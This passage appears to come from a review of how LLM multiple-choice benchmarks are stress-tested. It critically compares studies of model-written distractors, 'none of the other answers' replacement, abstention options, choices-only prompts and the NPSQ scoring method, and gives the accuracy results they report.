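The main weakness is that nobody seems to have checked whether the new distractors are wrong. Yang and colleagues instruct DeepSeek V3 to avoid anything that could be even partly correct, but they report no review by a clinician or a second model. One question in their prompts describes a man with a heart murmur and asks for "another possible finding". The correct answer is a murmur over the femoral artery. The symptoms point to a leaking aortic valve, which can also cause a bounding pulse or a nodding head. A path through the graph could easily lead to one of these, and avoiding the answer's own entry wouldn't prevent it.

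The drops in MedQA scores are consistent with this problem. They were all between 14.2 and 15.3 points, although the models' original scores ranged from 60% to 89%. Distractors that expose gaps in knowledge should usually hurt the best models less, whereas a question with two correct answers can make any model lose a point. This is only a hint, but without checking the questions, we can't tell how much of the 10-point average drop reflects missing medical knowledge.

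### How model-written distractors differ from human ones

When a language model writes the distractors, the test partly reflects that model's tendencies. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) had five models (Qwen 3 in three sizes, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS) write new distractors for university exams in biopsychology and immunopharmacology and for a set of general science questions. The models' distractors matched one another more often than they matched the human ones, and those from the three Qwen models were the most alike.

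This measure counts only identical distractors, so it misses rewordings. Zotos and colleagues also used one simple prompt, and more careful instructions might produce more variety. Still, the overlap means that distractors from several models may test much the same confusions and may miss some that teachers have seen in their students.

Model-written distractors can be too easy to rule out. In the first version of *SUREON*, a 2026 benchmark on surgical videos, the distractors were shorter and vaguer than the correct answers, which gave the answers away. Its developers then retrieved material to match the style of the correct answers and mixed distractors from several models.

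In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the same problem in questions about videos of young children. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B write the wrong options, giving it five frames from each video, the correct answer and human notes on the scene. Qwen3-VL-32B was also one of the models they tested.

A model may also have an advantage on distractors that it wrote itself. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found a hint of this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 113 legal questions, though the difference could be due to chance. Ovcharov advises against using a model to write distractors for a test of its own model family. DeepSeek V3 both wrote and answered Yang and colleagues' questions, and its average loss was the smallest of the six models, but only by 0.3 points.

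### Recognising the key and rejecting the rest

Another experiment by Ovcharov gives better evidence that a model recognises the right answer. He took 197 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same field of law, matched for type and length. Every option now stated the law correctly, so Sonnet 4.6 could no longer succeed by rejecting statements that sounded wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, or about nine questions. Most of its original score therefore didn't depend on implausible wrong options. If any borrowed answers also fit their new questions, the real loss was even smaller.

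*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked four open models why they rejected each distractor in Spanish medical exam questions and had a judge grade the reasons. Qwen3-8B rejected at least one distractor for a wrong reason in 38% of its correct answers, and Gemma-3-27B did so in 13%. The models were no less confident in correct answers that involved a wrong reason than in those with sound reasons.

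A model may know the right answer even if it gives a wrong reason for rejecting another option. Someone who knows that Jupiter is the heaviest planet can be wrong about Saturn's mass and still deserve the point. The written reasons may also differ from what determined the choice, and asking for them changed some of the answers. Even so, a correct choice is weak evidence that a model understands why the other options are wrong, and new wrong options could reveal where it doesn't.

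### Distractors that are partly or fully correct

The most effective distractors are close to the truth, so they are also the most likely to be defensible as answers. *Chronologic*, a 2026 test of how well models represent the past, includes distractors that a person marked in advance as "partially valid" but that earn no credit. These were the strongest distractors, beating the correct answer about two-thirds of the time when the options were compared by probability. A benchmark that keeps whichever distractors fool the most models will therefore tend to collect partly correct ones.

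A more predictable problem is that options borrowed from elsewhere can be correct. If the question is "Which of these is not a planet?", almost any borrowed option is a correct answer. Song and Park reviewed 30 questions that the models still got wrong after the switch to city names. In 15 of them, the stem contained a negation or an exception that the cities also satisfied, and in 6 more a city was a plausible answer. Only 9 pointed to a possible flaw in the original question, such as a wrong answer key.

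Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, found the same weakness in a much stronger model. He added options rather than replacing them, but took them from other questions in the same subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost 24.4 points on questions flagged as negative and 5.9 on the rest. In an audit of 200 questions, one set of reviews judged that 47 had more than one correct answer and another judged that 31 did, although 25 of the 31 remained unresolved. Comparing the score drops on negative and other questions is an easy first check for any study that borrows distractors.

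Removing bad distractors takes more work. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025) had five models write subtly flawed versions of mathematical statements and proofs. Changing a condition in a theorem can leave the theorem true, so the paper filtered these versions by votes from several models. Voting should catch individual mistakes, but models that find the same distractors plausible may also make the same mistakes.

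*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) sets a stricter rule for its questions on Arctic research papers. One model proposes four to six distractors, and a separate step checks each one. A distractor is kept only if specific evidence in the source paper contradicts it for the place and time in the question. Distractors that the source paper simply doesn't mention are rejected, because they could still be true. Neither Yang and colleagues' medical distractors nor the wrong options that Bayram borrowed were checked this way.

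## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

In the planet question, NOTA replacement removes Jupiter and puts "None of the other answers" in its place as the correct answer. The wrong options, Mars, Earth and Saturn, stay the same.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) make the best-known argument for this edit in *None of the Others*. A model might pick Jupiter as the planet with the greatest mass only because the word often appears near "greatest mass" in its training text. Once "none of the other answers" replaces Jupiter, the correct option has no such link to the question, and the model has to reject every planet on the list. "None" options also tend to be wrong in real exams, so a model that works by association should avoid them and could even score below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues therefore interpret a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the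 model relied on memorisation rather than reasoning.

This argument applies to only some kinds of memorisation. A model that has memorised "Jupiter" as the answer to this question has the information needed to detect that Jupiter is missing. One that has memorised only the letter B will also answer correctly if the new option takes Jupiter's place. The edit mainly penalises a looser habit of matching words in the question to words in the options. Memory and reasoning are also hard to separate on factual questions, because even an astronomer would answer this one from memory.

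### Losses on MMLU and a private exam

Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that has never been public. They tested models on both sets in English and Spanish, gave no worked examples and asked for only the letter of the answer. The models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access 2024.

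These losses are percentages of each model's original accuracy. On the English MMLU questions, average accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, from 66% to 30%. The table shows seven of the 16 models.

| Model | Original | Edited | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 12 | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 24 | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 11 | 28% |
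| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 26 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 48 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66% | 9% | 57 | 86% |

OpenAI's o3-mini dropped 24 points from 89%, a relative loss of 27%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started only 3 points lower but lost 46 points, or 53% of its original score. Relative losses can make a weak model look more robust than it is. Llama-2-7B lost about the same share as o3-mini, but it started at 40% and ended near the chance level of 25%, so it had few points to lose.

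GPT-3.5-turbo's score of 9% is far below what blind guessing would give. Missing knowledge alone can't explain a score that low, so the model must have avoided the "none" option.

DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, had the smallest relative loss, but its original scores look suspiciously low. It got 60% on the private exam in English and 77% in Spanish, while the other strong models each scored about the same in both languages. The scoring program may have had trouble reading its English answers. That would lower its baseline and make its loss look too small.

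Sánchez Salido and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had seen the questions in training. If they had, accuracy should fall more on the public test than on the private one, and more in a question's original language than in translation. Accuracy did fall more on the public test, but the two tests differ in subjects and in the number of options, so memorisation is only one possible reason.

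The language comparison came out the other way, although the paper's abstract claims it as further evidence. The average loss was only slightly larger in translation on both tests. On MMLU, which was written in English, it was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, which was written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

The effect varied by subject. On the private exam in English, o3-mini's chance-normalised score stayed at 0.98 in mathematics but fell from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. GPT-4o's score in literature fell from 0.82 to 0.12 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.84 to 0.11. A model that calculates an answer can immediately detect that the answer isn't among the options. In literature, a model usually has to judge which option fits best, and one of the remaining options may still fit fairly well.

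### Medical questions checked by a clinician

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the edit to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician then checked whether "none of the other answers" was correct, and 68 questions passed. The researchers asked six models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Original | Edited | Points lost | Questions lost |
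|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 26 |

(These figures come from the article's table. Its text assigns three of the drops to different models, but The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* agrees with the table.)

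The clinician's check makes this the most trustworthy evidence that the edit lowers accuracy. It is less useful for ranking the models, because each question is worth 1.5 points of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's loss could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points, and o3-mini's from 11 to 30. The order also differs from the MMLU results, where GPT-4o lost much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two tests differ in subject matter and in prompt, since Sánchez Salido and colleagues asked for a letter without reasoning.

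Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They take the drop in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. But the two versions are different tasks, even if the medicine is the same.

### The extra work of rejecting every option

On the original planet question, a model that scores each option only has to give Jupiter a higher score than Mars, Earth and Saturn. On the edited question, "none" has to beat the three planets:

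$$s_{\text{none}} > \max(s_{\text{Mars}}, s_{\text{Earth}}, s_{\text{Saturn}}).$$

When "none of the other answers" replaces Jupiter, Jupiter's score is no longer part of the comparison. A model can therefore rate Jupiter far above Saturn and still fail, if it rates Saturn above "none of the other answers".

Rejecting several options also gives the model several chances to make a mistake. Suppose it correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will reject all three only 73% of the time, because $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The same model could score close to 100% on the original question, where it only has to rate the correct option above the wrong ones.

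The test also depends on how often the model expects "none" to be correct. Take someone who is 90% sure that Jupiter is the heaviest planet and gives Saturn the other 10%. They know that exam writers make "none" the correct answer in only 5% of the questions that offer it. When they see the edited list, there are two explanations to weigh:

- Jupiter is the heaviest planet, and this is one of the rare questions where "none" is correct: $0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.045$.
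- Saturn is the heaviest planet, and the correct answer is listed as usual: $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$.

Saturn is about twice as likely to be the correct option, so choosing it is reasonable. If "none" were correct in a quarter of such questions, the numbers would be 0.225 for "none" and 0.075 for Saturn, and the same person, with the same knowledge of planets, should choose "none". This calculation ignores how exam writers choose their wrong options.

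Students also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an exam study by DiBattista and colleagues in which the average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%. That is a relative loss of 32%, about the same as GPT-4o's 31% on MMLU. The questions differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the students' result suggests that a drop this large can occur without memorisation.

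Educators also have the opposite worry, that students can answer correctly without knowing the original answer. For example, someone who thinks Neptune is the heaviest planet would correctly choose "none" on the edited question. Success after NOTA replacement therefore does not prove knowledge either.

### Testing the option itself

Tam and colleagues ran the most useful controls. They tested 28 models with chain-of-thought on MMLU questions they considered suitable, and replaced either the correct answer or a randomly chosen distractor with "none of the above". Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions, 67.4% when "none" replaced a distractor and 35.0% when it replaced the correct answer.

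Including "none of the other answers" as a wrong option lowered accuracy by about 6 points, while making it the correct answer lowered accuracy by 39. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model in the original format, scored 93.4% in that format, 86.2% when the phrase was a wrong option, and 59.2% when it was the correct answer.

Another control added "all of the above" as a fifth, always incorrect option. The models' scores then had a correlation of 0.990 with their original scores, compared with 0.869 when "none of the above" was the correct answer. This suggests that the presence of a familiar catch-all phrase doesn't by itself change the ranking much. The comparison is imperfect because this control added an option without removing one. Replacing a distractor with "none of the above" is a closer match, and it gave a correlation of 0.98.

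With the same questions and the same answers removed, changing the wording of the replacement option affects accuracy more than it should if the test measures knowledge or memorisation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the correct option 32.3% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 13.4% when it was worded "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 49.4% across four wordings.

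Tam and colleagues further trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "none" options, using a method that rewards correct responses over incorrect ones.

| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| MMLU, "none" correct | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, "none" wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |
| GPQA, "none" correct | 18.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, "none" wrong | 39.0% | 30.0% |

The model's accuracy doubled when "none" was the correct answer but hardly changed on the original questions. It probably hadn't learned many new facts, so something other than missing knowledge must have caused much of the earlier loss. Part of the gain came from choosing "none" more often, since accuracy fell when "none" was wrong. But the gain was larger than this drop on both tests, so the model also got somewhat better at recognizing when "none" was correct.

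### Questions with a second-best answer

Some questions ask for the best answer, and removing it can make another option correct. Tam and colleagues give the example of an MMLU question that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that already has the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", and the other options include "an embryo". Without "a fetus", a reasonable test-taker could choose "an embryo" as the closest stage, but the edited answer key lists "none of the other answers" as correct.

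Such questions are common. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which MMLU questions suited the edit. It accepted on average 73% of questions in science and mathematics subjects, 57% in the humanities and 50% in the social sciences. These labels are rough, because people agreed with GPT-4o on only 72% of a sample of 200. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, trained a small classifier for the same purpose and found that about 20% of MMLU questions ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one.

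Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered out only questions that already had options such as "none of the above" or "all of the above". If a fifth of the remaining questions still had a defensible answer among the other options after the edit, and o3-mini always chose it, those questions alone would lower its accuracy from 89% to 71%. Its measured accuracy was 65%, so flawed questions could explain up to 18 of the 24 points it lost. This assumes that o3-mini was equally accurate on flawed and sound questions. By the same reasoning, flawed questions could explain at most 17 of the 46 points that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost.

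The medical results support this too. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 questions after a clinician checked them, so without the check the test could have contained many invalid questions. Many medical exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and when that answer is removed, the second-best option can easily become a defensible answer.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

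*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tested whether models merely choose the option that seems least wrong. It started with factual questions from MMLU and MedMCQA that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options, which excluded most lucky guesses and order effects.

Even on these questions, GPT-4o chose the correct "none" option only about 60% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 23% of the time on MMLU and 25% on MedMCQA. A model that consistently answers a question correctly may therefore still fail to reject the wrong options.

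The paper then turned each option into a statement and asked the models whether it was true. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the correct statements but rejected only 73.0% of the incorrect ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97.2% and 41.7%. A model that classified only one option as true should have rejected nearly all the others. But a general tendency to say yes would also produce low rejection rates, and the models were better at recognising true statements than false ones in almost every test.

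The paper also compared the models' confidence in correct statements with their confidence in the most convincing incorrect one. For four open models, confidence in the incorrect statement was 84% to 99% as high. However, the average for incorrect statements includes only those the model wrongly accepted, and leaving out the confident rejections makes the two averages look closer than they are.

Another of the paper's experiments replaced the correct option with meaningless characters instead of "none of the above" and told the models they could respond with "no answer". With worked examples, GPT-4o gave that response about 60% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini about 33%. GPT-4o's failures therefore aren't due only to the wording of a printed option.

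Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measure how much a model depends on weak alternatives while keeping the correct answer available. They take several questions about the same passage, put all their options into one list and ask the model to match each question with an answer. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, but one that picks the least implausible of four options may lose points because the list now includes plausible answers to the other questions.

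On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The least-incorrect hypothesis therefore describes weak models much better than the strongest ones. Some loss is expected from the added competition, but the length of the list didn't cause it. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as in the ordinary test.

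Whether a model chooses "none" can depend more on how convincing the other options are than on the "none" option itself. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct (2026)* tested decision models, which assign probabilities to the choices in a list, on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. When the wrong options came from unrelated examples, the models chose "none" 93% to 100% of the time. With each example's own distractors, they did so 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, but only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a legal dataset. The models had no general aversion to the phrase, but they failed to choose it when a wrong option looked good enough.

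A model can also choose a wrong option because it is familiar. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options (2026)*, Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". It chose that answer only 3.2% of the time and picked a well-known name 67.5% of the time. This is closer to the association that Sánchez Salido and colleagues have in mind, although a model can prefer famous names without having seen the test.

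### Making "none" correct only some of the time

If "none" is correct in every edited question, a model that always chooses it scores 100%. Elhady and colleagues avoid this by replacing a randomly chosen option, so with four options "none" is correct about a quarter of the time. They leave best-answer questions unchanged and put "none" at the end of the list. They also give five worked examples, so that the model will usually see "none" as the correct answer at least once.

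Across six benchmarks and 18 open models, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. The drop is much smaller than in the earlier studies because most questions keep their correct answer. On four-option questions, a model that never chose "none" and otherwise did as well as before would lose a quarter of its score, or about 18 points from 70.8%. The models lost about 12. The combined score doesn't show how often the models missed a correct "none" and how often they chose it wrongly.

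The paper's largest contrast is between Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 19.7 points, and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which lost 7.3. Elhady and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps. But Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, while the reasoning version fell from 60.8% to 53.4%. The reasoning version had less room to drop because it started lower, and it still finished slightly behind on this measure.

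Always placing "none" last is also a problem, because models may treat it differently in different positions. In *When No Answer Is Correct (2026)*, a study of questions about videos, Qwen3-VL-8B chose a correct "none of the above" 18.2% of the time when it was option A and 29.6% when it was option C. Its average over the four positions was 24.9%, no better than chance. After the correct answer was removed, the models in this study chose wrong options with almost as much confidence as before, so their confidence was little help in detecting these errors.

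Eltahir and colleagues count the two kinds of mistake separately. They removed the correct answer from two of every five QuALITY questions and included "none of these" as an option in every question.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Wrong option chosen when the answer was missing | "None" chosen when the answer was listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
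| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 56.3% | 14.6% |

The two newest Gemini models no longer avoid "none". They were more likely to choose it wrongly than to miss it when it was correct. If "none" had replaced the correct answer in every question, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have scored about 88%, close to its original 91.6%, and its score would not have reflected how often it chose "none" when a correct answer was available. Testing a model only on questions where "none" is correct can therefore make it look too good as well as too bad.

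The edit can still be a useful way to make old questions harder. Tam and colleagues found that questions with "none" as the correct answer separated strong models from weak ones better than the originals did. The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 27% of models grew in all four subject groups, for example from 37 to 47 points in science and mathematics. However, the wider gap doesn't show which ability separates the stronger models from the weaker ones.

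### "None of the above" and "I don't know"

In a medical setting, a model that fails to choose "none of the other answers" when it is correct could accept a wrong diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore included this replacement for the correct answer in their CLEAR tests, and also tried "I don't know" and "I need assistance" in its place. They used the same medical questions and 17 models as before.

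On the difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 did much worse when the correct answer was missing. Given three wrong options and no correct one, it chose "none of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" in 25% of cases, and "I need assistance" in 20%. GPT-4o chose "none of the above" only about 30% of the time.

Guo and colleagues argue that pattern matching can't be the whole explanation, because all three options serve the same purpose but models treat them differently. They suggest that models become less cautious when an option gives them less authority, and they suspect the cause is training that rewards helpful responses. But the three options don't mean the same thing. If Jupiter isn't listed, someone who knows that it is the heaviest planet can truthfully answer "none of the above", but not "I don't know".

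The journal cases are also a poor fit for the edit. The question in each is "What would you do next?", so removing the best step may leave a reasonable second choice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how close the wrong options were to the right answer. GPT-5.2's 50% therefore measures how often it rejected the remaining options, and some of the choices it made when it didn't reject them may have been defensible.

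They also report that the gap in accuracy between choosing a correct answer and choosing a correct "none" grows with model size, and they call this gap a "humility deficit". Part of the growth occurs because a tiny model that guesses blindly has the same accuracy on both versions. It therefore has no gap, but this isn't evidence of humility.

In a separate test, models could choose "I don't know" as well as "none of the above", and were told to choose "I don't know" when they weren't certain. On average, they did so in 5% to 9% of cases, depending on the question set, while choosing a wrong medical option in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. This is better evidence of overconfidence than the replacement test, because the models had separate options for rejecting the other answers and for being unsure.

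Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues built a benchmark on a similar idea in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the correct answer from medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which they presented as a decision that affects a patient's safety.

### Whether reasoning models still lose accuracy

The reasoning models of early 2025 also became less accurate, but by less than most others. On the 68 questions that a clinician had checked, DeepSeek-R1 answered 6 fewer correctly after the change and o3-mini 11 fewer, while the four ordinary models answered between 18 and 26 fewer. The drops for both reasoning models were statistically significant. Invalid questions are unlikely to explain them, so these models did sometimes choose a wrong option when the correct one had been replaced.

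When Elhady and colleagues let models reason on three versions of MMLU, two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 2.0 and 2.5 points, compared with an average of 5.2 for all 14 models tested. The same two models lost more than 4 points when they had to answer directly. This supports the idea that working through a question helps a model notice a missing answer.

Prompting an ordinary model to reason helps less reliably. In the CLEAR tests, chain-of-thought raised the average share of correct "none" answers by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the journal cases. In the tests by Elhady and colleagues, it reduced the average loss only from 5.6 points to 5.2.

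In the newest tests, Eltahir and colleagues turned off or minimised reasoning where they could, so the results don't show how a 2026 model performs when it can reason at length. Given its two error rates, Gemini 3.8 Flash could have answered at most about 85% of the mixed QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 95.5% of the originals. Repeating the test with reasoning on would show how much of that drop comes from limiting the model's reasoning.

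## Answering from the options alone

The edits described so far leave the question in place and change the options. The choices-only test keeps the options and removes the question. The model sees "A. Mars; B. Jupiter; C. Earth; D. Saturn" and has to pick the correct answer, which should be impossible. If it still beats chance across a whole benchmark, the options contain usable cues. Editing the options can then change the model's ordinary score by adding or removing cues, even though the model knows just as much as before. (NOTA replacement, for example, removes every cue in the wording of the correct answer.)

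*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from ARC. The question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

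### Separating cues from letter habits

A score above 25% isn't enough to show that the options contain cues, because a model may favour a letter that is often correct. Ovcharov found such a case when he tested models on 8,128 questions from the Ukrainian judges' exam. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29.0% of the questions. A habit like this earns a score of

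$$\sum_j q_j p_j$$

on its own, where $q_j$ is the share of the model's answers at position $j$ and $p_j$ the share of correct answers there. For Llama 3.1 8B the sum is 28.7%, which leaves only half a point for cues.

Ovcharov also ran the answer-moving test on 400 of these items without the question. If a model did not use the text of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer at D would equal the share of all its answers that were D. Its accuracies at the four positions would therefore add up to 100%, however strong its position bias. The totals were 201% for GPT-5.6, 143% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 109% for Amazon's Nova Pro, though chance could explain Nova Pro's excess over 100%. Sonnet scored 12% with the correct answer at A and 65% with it at D, so it had a strong position bias but also used the text.

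### Memory, cues or a guessed question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama-2-70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so models may be able to identify the correct answers by their style.

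The first hypothesis was that the models had memorised the tests. Three prompts checked this by restoring the question and making the options useless. One listed the correct answer four times, so the planet question would offer Jupiter at A, B, C and D. Another left the space after each letter empty, and the third had no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline on these prompts, and this happened just once, by a small margin.

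The result is evidence against models having memorised the letters of the correct answers, but they could still have memorised the text. A model that remembers "Jupiter" as the correct answer from this set of four planets could use that memory in the choices-only test. The memory wouldn't help if all four options said "Jupiter" or were empty.

The second hypothesis was that the models used cues, either in single options or in how the options compare with one another. To separate these, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. They scored each model as if it then guessed among the options it had accepted, so accepting the correct answer and one other option earned 50%, and accepting only wrong options earned zero. Rejecting every option earned 25%. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they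 saw all the options together, which suggests that they also compared the options. However, this scoring may exaggerate the role of comparison, because a model that accepts all four options gets 25% even if it is more confident in the correct one.

The third hypothesis was that the models guessed the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, the models were about as accurate this way as in the plain choices-only test, and in 11 of 12 cases the model's own question worked better than a random one from the benchmark. The researchers also checked by hand 50 of Llama-2-70B's correct answers on ARC. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the invented question, and about 18 of those questions had the same meaning as the original. Recovering the question explains some of the correct answers in this sample, but not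 most.

### Reasoning models without the question

The models in the 2024 study saw 5 to 25 worked examples, which could have taught them what correct answers in each benchmark look like. The 2025 study by Balepur and colleagues used no examples. It tested 12 newer models, with and without reasoning, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level set. All still beat chance when shown only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

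Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the choices, and in 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 Mini only slightly in the choices-only test.

On Super GPQA, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) scored almost as well without the question as with it when they answered without reasoning first. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these models' ordinary scores may come from cues in the options. This is possible, but a small gap doesn't prove it, because a model can get different questions right in the two tests. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned, so the question did help them in that case.

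Balepur and colleagues argue that some success from the options alone isn't shallow. They read 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC questions, half of them from correct answers. Some relied on trivial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the only number with a 5 in it. In others, the model rejected options that were false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass, or tried to work out the missing question. Someone who sees four planets, guesses that the question is about size and picks Jupiter has used real knowledge of astronomy. When a model guessed the question and picked the correct option, its guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option.

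Written reasoning may not reflect what determined a model's choice, so the researchers tested this. GPT-5 could predict the models' choices from their reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted, such as duplicated options. The reasoning is therefore informative, though possibly incomplete. A model could also "guess" the missing question because it saw that question in training. None of the guesses matched the original word for word, but a model can remember a question without its exact wording.

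*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of 12 benchmarks, builds on this distinction. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone but guess the missing question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this criterion reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. The 6% may be too low, because the audit also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that remembers a question will also guess it correctly. The share of questions with shortcuts was 12% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and 31% on HellaSwag.

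### Measuring the influence of the question

Comparing accuracy with and without the question shows how much the question helps on average. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure its influence on each option. Their score, the normalised probability shift by the question (NPSQ), is

$$\text{NPSQ}(x) = \frac{\log P(x \mid Q, C) - \log P(x \mid C)}{-\log P(x \mid C)}.$$

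Here $P(x \mid Q, C)$ is the probability the model gives option $x$ when it sees the question $Q$ and the list of options $C$, and $P(x \mid C)$ is the probability it gives $x$ without the question. The numerator is the change that the question causes, and the denominator is the largest increase possible. The score is 1 if the question makes the model certain of the option, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it makes the option less likely. The evaluator counts the option with the highest score as the model's answer.

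Suppose a model prefers Saturn before it sees the planet question.

| Option | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.60 |
| Jupiter | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Earth | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.60 |
| Saturn | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.36 |

Ordinary scoring picks Saturn, which still has the highest probability. NPSQ picks Jupiter, because the question raised its probability the most relative to how much it could have risen.

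Cho and colleagues tested NPSQ by replacing a distractor with irrelevant text, similar to the magnet options that misled older models. When the text was "Hello, everyone.", Llama 3.1 8B chose it on 93% of HellaSwag questions under cloze scoring, because the phrase is common, and accuracy fell by 54 points. With NPSQ, the model almost never chose it. NPSQ was less robust when the model saw a labelled list. On MMLU, a distractor that told the model to ignore the other options drew 27% of answers under ordinary scoring and 10% with NPSQ. Subtracting a baseline can't fully undo a planted option's effect on the rest of the list.

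They also counted how often the options influenced a choice more than the question did, by splitting the model's preference for its top option over the runner-up into the part present without the question and the part the question added. The first part was larger in about 20% to 40% of cases with listed options and 50% to 60% with cloze scoring. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with labelled options, such choices made up about a fifth of the correct answers.

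NPSQ measures what the question contributes to a choice, which isn't the same as whether the model knows the answer. A choice can be correct and well founded even if the question adds little to it. NPSQ can also reject the answer the model would give. If adding the question lowers Jupiter's probability from 0.70 to 0.65 and raises Saturn's from 0.10 to 0.30, the model will probably still answer Jupiter, which is correct, but NPSQ selects Saturn.

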